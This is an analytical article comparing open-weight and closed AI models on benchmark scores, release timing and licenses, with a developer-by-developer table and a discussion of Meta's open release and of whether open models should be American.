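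One possible explanation is that developers of open models had tuned them to public tests. Another is that closed models are better at the new kinds of work. The results give some support to the second explanation. Kimi still had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test that stayed in the index, but it scored only 34 percent on the new scientific test, compared with 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

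In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and choose benchmarks that were important in each. They measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era, and find that this time halved with each era. The trend is encouraging for open models, but three eras give only two comparisons, and matching the model that began an era is easier than matching the current leader.

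That difference may explain why Lambert was less optimistic in March. He put the gap at six to 18 months and thought it more likely to grow. He argued that closed labs were moving into specialized work whose training data is not on the public web, and that agents are harder to copy by distillation than chatbots. Open models could catch up with each new idea faster while the leaders also moved ahead faster. Lambert judged his range rather than calculating it, and Raschka's figures for the best open releases since then are mostly lower.

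For safety, the gap between open and closed models in dangerous abilities matters more than the gap in general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on an index of hacking ability from Epoch AI, a research group. GLM-5.3, the best open model he ranked, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarized this result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. The new model scored 64 percent on a separate cyber index from Artificial Analysis, compared with 41 percent for Kimi K3, so the gap has probably narrowed.

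### Where Meta sits

The table gives each developer's position. "The leader" is Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 on both editions of the index used here.

| Developer | Open model | Closed model | How far the open model trails | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder Full | 17 points behind Wonder Full | Custom, limits on large hosts |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 4 | Well over 20 points behind Gemini (estimate) | Apache 2.0 |
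| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-6 | Almost 20 months (estimate) | Apache 2.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B (2025) | Qwen3-Max (2025) | Less than a quarter of the size | Apache 2.0 |
| xAI | Grok 2 | Later Grok models | One year at release | Custom, no training of other models |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | None known to be stronger | 12 points behind the leader | Limits on large hosts (Kimi K3) |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | None known to be stronger | 26 points behind the leader | MIT |
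| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | None known to be stronger | 26 points behind the leader | Custom, security review for the largest companies |
| Mistral | Large 4 | None known to be stronger | 20 points behind the leader (older edition) | Apache 2.0 (Large 3) |
| Amazon | Ergo | None known to be stronger | 20 points behind the leader | Custom, use policy and revenue sharing |
| Anthropic | None | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

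Among the American companies that keep a stronger model closed, Meta is the most generous in the size and timing of its open release. Muse Spark Open has about seven times as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss model and 26 times as many as Gemma 4 31B. Meta opened Muse Spark Open ten weeks after launch, while xAI took a year to open Grok 2. The gap between Meta's open model and its best one is large, but it appears to be smaller than the gap between Google's open and closed models.

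Meta's license is stricter than those of Google and OpenAI, which let anyone host their open models for free. Its terms are closer to those Moonshot and Amazon attach to their best models, though Meta's open model is well below its best.

### Whether the world's open models should be American

Wang defended the October release by saying that most of the world's AI will run on open models, and that these should be American. Some evidence supports his prediction about open models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks AI, one of the companies hosting them, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But the figures are five months apart, and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT.

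Open models could also process most of the tokens while closed ones do most of the valuable work. In March, Lambert expected roughly this split, with closed models handling the hardest jobs and small open ones taking over repetitive tasks. Meta's plans are closer to this split than Wang's prediction is, since Meta is bringing the closed Muse Wonder to its personal agent.

The case for American models is partly about customer demand. Lambert says Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers want a good open model and worry about depending on China in the long term. If a Chinese company stopped publishing new models, businesses that had built their products around its models would have to switch to another developer's.

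The same worry applies to American suppliers when the customer is in another country. Constantin reports that Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin in October that open source is Europe's only route to independence. The chairman has models to promote, as Wang does, but a European company has reason to care about the license as well as the developer's nationality. DeepSeek's MIT license gives that company more freedom than Meta's license does.

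Lambert estimated that Muse Spark Open and Beam had roughly halved the gap between American open models and the best Chinese models. In mid-October, Muse Spark Open was still seven points behind, with 39 against 46. Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 55, widening the gap to 16 points by the time Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

Ergo made up much of that difference in December. It is eight points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on the newer edition of the index, and about three months behind by Raschka's measure. Wang's argument is therefore a good reason for Meta to keep publishing models, but Muse Spark Open no longer does much to put American models in the lead. Only one of Meta's known models, Muse Wonder Full, scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Meta is keeping it closed.
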